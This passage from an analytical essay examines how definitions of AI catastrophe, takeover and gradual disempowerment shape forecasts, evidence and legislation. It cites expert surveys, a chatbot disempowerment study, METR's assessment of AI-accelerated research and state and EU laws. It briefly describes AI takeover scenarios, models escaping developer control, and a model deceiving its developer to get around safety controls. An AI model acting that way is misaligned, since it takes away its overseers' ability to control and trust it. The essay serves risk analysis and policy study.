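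| Accumulative risk | Institutions take longer to recover from shocks of similar size | Recovery gets faster even as AI causes more incidents |
| Gradual disempowerment | As people do less of the work, their spending and votes have less effect | AI does most of the work, and people still steer firms and governments |

Graded control has no row because it makes no prediction until someone says how far control will fall and when.

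A test of gradual disempowerment would naturally start with the two shares of American GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite, about 60 percent for labour and 70 percent for consumer spending. If AI replaces workers, labour's share should fall. But it would also fall if AI did most of the work for human owners who stayed firmly in charge. A lower labour share would therefore be evidence against the view that AI is an ordinary technology, but it would not show that people were losing control.

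Consumer spending separates those possibilities better. If labour's share halved to 30 percent and consumer spending stayed near 70 percent, households would be getting their money from profits, savings or the state, and firms would still have a reason to make what people want. If consumer spending fell along with wages, more of the economy would be firms and governments buying from one another, as in Critch's production web. A fall could also have a more ordinary cause, because a country building power stations and data centres spends a smaller share of its income on consumption for a while.

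Forecasters could make such predictions much more precise. Statisticians calculate labour's share in several ways that treat the self-employed differently, so a forecaster should name one series. The forecast can also start from a level of AI ability instead of a calendar year. For example, a forecaster might predict that labour's share will fall below 45 percent within ten years of AI becoming able to do most office work more cheaply than people. If the share were still 58 percent by then, an important part of the theory would have failed, however long the catastrophe itself was supposed to take.

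Accumulative risk is harder to track, because no official statistic measures a society's resilience the way national accounts measure income. The speed of repair would be a good substitute. In the simple model of accumulating damage described earlier, a society that repairs 20 percent of its remaining damage each year needs about three years to repair half of it. If the rate drops to 10 percent, it needs about six and a half years. Researchers could look for such a slowdown by comparing how long hospitals, banks or electricity companies take to recover from similar failures. If AI-related incidents doubled while recovery times shortened, that would count against the hypothesis.

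A point of no return is the hardest of the four to test once it has passed. Before then, besides running drills without AI, researchers could count how often opponents of an AI system get it changed or withdrawn.

### Evidence from chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far of disempowerment in practice, concerns individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

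The study counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for these harms. The potential is severe when, for example, a chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user hands over decisions in many areas of life. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars, for example, is no less able to live by their values.

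A small model first filtered out conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

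The rates varied by subject, with moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use. The study also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user sending a message written by the chatbot and then regretting it. It found distortion of reality in 0.048 percent of conversations, distortion of actions in 0.018 percent, and no distortion of value judgements. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

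Sharma and colleagues used a loose test of whether the model's ratings matched human ones, which matters for such rare events. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but this counts a "severe" rating as agreement when a person would have chosen "moderate". If the model wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in a thousand as severe, those mistakes would outnumber the severe cases of distorted reality that the study found.

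It is doubtful that any of this bears on control over civilisation. The study describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what it measured. People could get excellent, honest advice from chatbots and still lose their jobs and political influence to AI, or take terrible romantic advice from a chatbot while humans remain firmly in control. A fall in the rate from 0.076 to 0.01 percent would be good for users, but it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether voters will still have political influence in 2060.

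The paper suggests one connection. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, and their members increasingly let the AI decide what is worth doing, important work could drift away from human values even though humans officially still do it. This is plausible, but researchers would have to study offices, newspapers and ministries to test it.

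A finding with more bearing on the theory is that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. In a separate experiment, a model that Anthropic had trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reward systems that reduce human influence, and the thumbs-up ratings are a small example of how users' approval could do the same. Companies that trained chatbots only on such ratings might unintentionally make the problem worse.

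The study also found that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback. The kind of person who gives feedback may have changed over that time, so it would be unwise to treat the trend as a measure of humanity's declining control.

### Faster progress at one company

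The older framing makes a more specific prediction, that one project will pull away from the rest. So far the leading AI companies have usually stayed within months of one another. But in November 2026, the evaluation group METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

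A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI's own help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

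Bostrom's argument needs this mechanism, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Whether it leads towards a decisive strategic advantage depends on what rivals are doing. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If it alone doubles its pace, after a year it will be fifteen months ahead, measured by how long the others would need to reach its current position at their old pace. If everyone doubles their pace, the gap shrinks to six weeks.

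There are signs that the speed-up extends beyond one company. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress across the field and tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't seen. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, though that figure doesn't measure the rivals' pace. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

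Figures for the whole industry can also hide how fast each company is growing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster even without either company's growth speeding up.

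A single leap forward is also weak evidence. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic made a sudden advance with its Mythos model. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the company interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI. The paper also quotes Anthropic's admission that it could not publicly substantiate this finding, its most direct piece of evidence.

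METR's finding should therefore raise the probability of a lone winner slightly. If acceleration at one company is 1.5 times as likely when a sudden takeover is coming as when it isn't, the 4 percent in the earlier example rises to about 6 percent. Evidence that Anthropic's lead was growing month by month while others failed to copy its methods would raise the probability much more.

Outsiders may not get that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This is also modest evidence about points of no return, because independent experts got unusually close access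 to a leading company, but the company decided how much of what they learned the public could see.

Agreeing on a warning sign in advance doesn't end the argument either. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

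Measurement is also becoming a problem. Anthropic's models increasingly reach the top of the scale on the company's own tests, which leaves less room to see further improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. The decisive strategic advantage framing makes the clearest predictions of any of these framings, but the evidence for or against it is mostly inside a few companies, whereas labour's share of national income is public.

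## How the definition changes risk estimates and laws

In the earlier example, METR's evidence of faster progress raised the estimate from 4 to about 6 percent. Changing the question can raise an estimate much more. In one study, the median answer from the same eleven people rose from 0.12 percent to 7.6 percent when the question covered a wider range of AI disasters before 2100.

### The question AI researchers answered

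A widely quoted estimate of the risk comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part, about 15 percent of those contacted. Some respondents answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

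| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause this outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. The much smaller 2022 survey produced the same two medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

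The format of a question can affect risk estimates even more than its content does. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of other unlikely events for comparison.

By the test for dilution, the AI Impacts question sets the right threshold, because it counts disempowerment only if it is as permanent and severe as extinction. But it doesn't specify how much influence people would have to lose, and it combines the two outcomes in a single probability. Suppose two researchers both answer 10 percent. One thinks there is a 9 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance that people survive without power, while the other thinks the reverse. The survey records the same answer for both, although their disagreement matters a great deal for policy.

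For another survey question, researchers assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100 percent among possible long-run outcomes, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was also 5 percent, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that most of these answers refer to extinction or severe disempowerment. But the mean was 9 percent, well below the 16.2 percent in the table. Some respondents may think permanent disempowerment would not be extremely bad, or people may give lower numbers when their answers have to add up to 100, but the survey can't show which.

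People often leave out the second half of the question when they report the answers. The survey paper's heading for these results mentions only human extinction, and Grey and Segerie describe the 14.4 percent as "extinction risk". A researcher who expected people to live on under the rule of machines is then counted as having expected extinction.

Newer studies still combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of that question to an audience at Harvard, whose mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models instead. Almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause of the disaster, but their probabilities still covered both outcomes together.

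*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that estimates should separate extinction from the permanent loss of human influence. The two probabilities can't simply be added, because extinction also ends human influence. If a forecaster puts extinction at 3 percent and the permanent loss of human influence, by extinction or otherwise, at 8 percent, the combined risk is 8 percent, not 11, and the chance that people survive without influence is 5 percent.

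### Sceptics and worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has done more to separate the outcomes. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, worked with 89 experts. Despite its name, the tournament asked about extinction and mass death, but not whether survivors might permanently lose control of their future. The AI experts thought extinction from AI this century was roughly ten times as likely as the superforecasters did. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

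To find out why people disagree about AI risk, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts worried about AI for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read, argued and made forecasts. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if it began before 2100 and kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

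Rosenberg later explained on the EA Forum that the team considered several definitions and some key people on the worried side agreed to this one. This definition is much narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's. A tyranny that ruled billions of people forever would not qualify, nor would a world in which AI systems made every important decision and people lived comfortably as their dependants.

By the end of the study, the median sceptic put this catastrophe at 0.12 percent and the median worried expert at 20 percent. Participants also gave forecasts for a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average wellbeing falling below 4 on a ten-point scale.

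| Outcome | Sceptics | Worried experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Any of the wider bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the wider bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

Including milder outcomes makes the ratio between the two groups' risk estimates much smaller but widens the gap in percentage points. The ratio and the gap both shrink only when the period is also extended to a thousand years.

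The size of the sceptics' own estimate may matter more for policy than either measure of disagreement. Many people might leave a risk of 0.12 percent (about 1 in 830) to specialists, but few would ignore a risk of 7.6 percent (about 1 in 13). One sceptic wrote that governments should respond in the same way whether the chance that 60 percent of humanity will die is 1 percent or 25 percent.

Although the two groups gave similar estimates of the risk over a thousand years, they feared different things. The worried experts gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02 percent. But the sceptics thought it more likely that people would misuse AI in ways that greatly reduce human wellbeing, at 4 percent compared with the worried experts' 2 percent. The worried experts also placed nearly all of their risk before 2100, while the sceptics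 thought a disaster between 2200 and 3023 more likely than one this century. Two people who both put the risk at "about a third" may therefore disagree about whether humanity has decades or centuries to prepare.

Participants in the study also forecast human disempowerment, giving the year, if any, by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". Displacement required a gap in power between AI and humans at least as wide as the one between humans and other animals in 2023. The worried experts' median was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

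The typical worried expert thought AI would probably be in charge by 2045, but put the chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 20 percent. If "catastrophe" also covered any displacement of humans, that expert's estimate would rise to over 50 percent with no change in what they expected to happen.

Some participants didn't think this displacement would necessarily be bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good. Counting every future that meets this definition as a catastrophe would dilute the concept, because the forecasters might welcome some of them.

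The study had only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them because their views differed, so it can't show what experts in general believe. It is better evidence of how the definition changes risk estimates, because the same people answered each version of the question.

### Lower thresholds, higher probabilities

A larger panel's forecasts show how much an estimate can depend on the threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, the median expert gave a 1 percent chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly.

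A newspaper could accurately report that experts think an "AI catastrophe" by 2050 is more likely than not, or very unlikely, depending on the definition. Nor can people simply be sorted into optimists and pessimists. In 2022 the superforecasters were far less worried than the experts about extinction, but in 2026 they were slightly more worried about the smaller disaster.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts could count an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in damage, or did less tangible harm on a similar scale, such as destroying democratic norms. They put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 types of risk in the study, assuming no new measures against AI risks.

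If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

The risks overlap, so the true figure implied by the answers could be much lower. Still, 85 percent would be implausibly high for anything like extinction. It is less surprising for $100 billion in damage, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost, by the comparison Carlsmith used for his trillion-dollar premise. MIT argues that most systems for managing risk would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is easy to accept for a million deaths but less obvious for a financial loss of about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and readers can't tell from the headline figure which of the two the experts had in mind.

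### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Lawmakers have set an even lower threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (roughly, one of the most advanced general-purpose systems) will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

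New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced an earlier term with "catastrophic risk" and adopted California's thresholds (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

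The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread widely. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. This threshold helps regulators decide which models to examine, but it doesn't set how severe a harm has to be.

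An accident that killed 51 people could meet the American threshold, although extinction would kill about 160 million times as many. The laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which a government can reasonably demand to prevent 51 deaths. A law that applied only to existential catastrophes would also be hard to enforce, because such a catastrophe could leave no government able to enforce it.

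A definition of catastrophe can be severe or mild, and precise or vague, and existing definitions cover all four combinations. Ord's definition is severe but leaves the exact amount of lost potential vague. The Forecasting Research Institute's is just as severe and gives exact figures, though checking them could take a million years. California's is mild and fairly precise, while the EU's is vague and covers some much milder harms. California's definition is precise mostly about the size of the harm, so courts would still have to decide what is "foreseeable" and when a model has "materially" contributed.

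A precise threshold also makes it easy to see when someone lowers it, whereas the meaning of "disempowerment" could broaden just as much without anyone being able to say when. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 required harm to more than 100 people. Halving that number to 50 was a vertical expansion in Haslam's sense, but anyone can see the change by comparing the two texts.

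The legal term "catastrophic risk" would dilute the concept of existential catastrophe only if people confused the two. Someone would be confusing them, for example, by inferring that legislators in California and New York take human extinction seriously because those states' laws recognise "catastrophic risk" from AI.

### Slow losses and single incidents

A gradual loss of influence would probably fall outside the American definitions. Suppose AI systems from a dozen companies replace most workers, and politicians begin to ignore people whose taxes they no longer need. Nobody has died in an incident, and lost wages and lost political influence are not property damage. The systems may also have done exactly what their owners wanted, so none has escaped anyone's control.

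New York also requires companies to report some lesser events. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Both rules concern what a single model does, so they don't cover what worries Kulveit and colleagues, which is what happens to a society full of obedient models.

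Accumulative risk also fits the definition poorly. If forty separate AI system failures each killed five people, 200 people would die, but no single incident would come near the threshold. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, the final cyberattack on three continents might well qualify, but the years of propaganda and distrust that left society unable to recover from it would not.

The EU's wording leaves more room to cover a lasting loss of democratic control, which would harm both fundamental rights and society as a whole. But a regulator would have to show that the danger came from the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and ordinary models used in thousands of offices might do as much to displace people. The duties for systemic risk also fall on the company that provides the model. That company can test whether the model helps people make weapons, but it has little say over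 whether a ministry keeps its human staff.

Other kinds of law may therefore suit these problems better. MIT suggests competition policy and labour protections alongside controls on the models themselves. Slow changes can also have precise thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index to ask how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight that are now democracies would become authoritarian. A legislature could use a similar measure, for example by requiring an inquiry if labour's share of national income fell below 45 percent. Such a fall would be far short of a catastrophe, but the rule would set a definite point at which someone had to respond to a gradual change.

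### One term or several

A broad term lets people who disagree about how AI might ruin the future campaign together for more research or stronger oversight. It also draws attention to dangers that a narrow term leaves out. For example, under the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition, a forecaster who was certain that AI would bring about a permanent tyranny with billions of people living under it would have to report a risk of zero.

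*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a similar case for unity. Many people who worry about AI were tempted to embrace the book because they thought any attention to the risk was good. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended it to general readers, although they were less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares about its main premise.

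Collier, who is also worried about superintelligent AI, disagrees with this approach. She argues that even slightly different stories of AI takeover call for different research and policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In her view, this proposal follows from very specific beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter. Someone who expects several AIs to become more capable and power-seeking over several years has more reason to study them closely and try to catch them misbehaving.

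Her examples are all takeovers by power-seeking AI systems. The remedies differ even more if the danger is gradual disempowerment. An honest AI might pass a test for deception even though it had made its users' labour worthless. Who owned the AI, how governments taxed it and whether citizens could still remove their leaders would matter much more.

A government needs separate estimates of the risks of sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment to choose between programmes that each reduce only one of them. Suppose it puts the total risk at 10 percent, and one programme would halve the takeover risk while another would halve the disempowerment risk. If takeover accounts for 9 of the 10 points, the first programme removes 4.5 points and the second removes 0.5. If disempowerment accounts for 9, the figures are reversed. But a general slowdown in AI development that cut both risks by 30 percent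 would remove 3 points in either case, so the government could calculate its benefit from the total alone.

Collier's argument is therefore strongest for targeted policies, and a broad term does less harm when a policy would work against every kind of disaster. Even then, the total should include only outcomes of roughly equal severity. If half of the 10 points stood for events that kill fifty people, the total would greatly overstate the harm the slowdown would prevent.

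Forecasters could also show how much of an estimate depends on the definition. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET recommends reporting both what people have evidence for, like the lower figure, and what they can't rule out, like the higher one.

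The same approach would work for outcomes that only some people regard as catastrophic. A forecaster might give a 4 percent chance of a future that nearly everyone would consider as bad as extinction, and a 12 percent chance of either that or a future in which people are prosperous but powerless. Readers could then decide whether to count the other 8 percentage points based on how bad they think the second kind of future would be.
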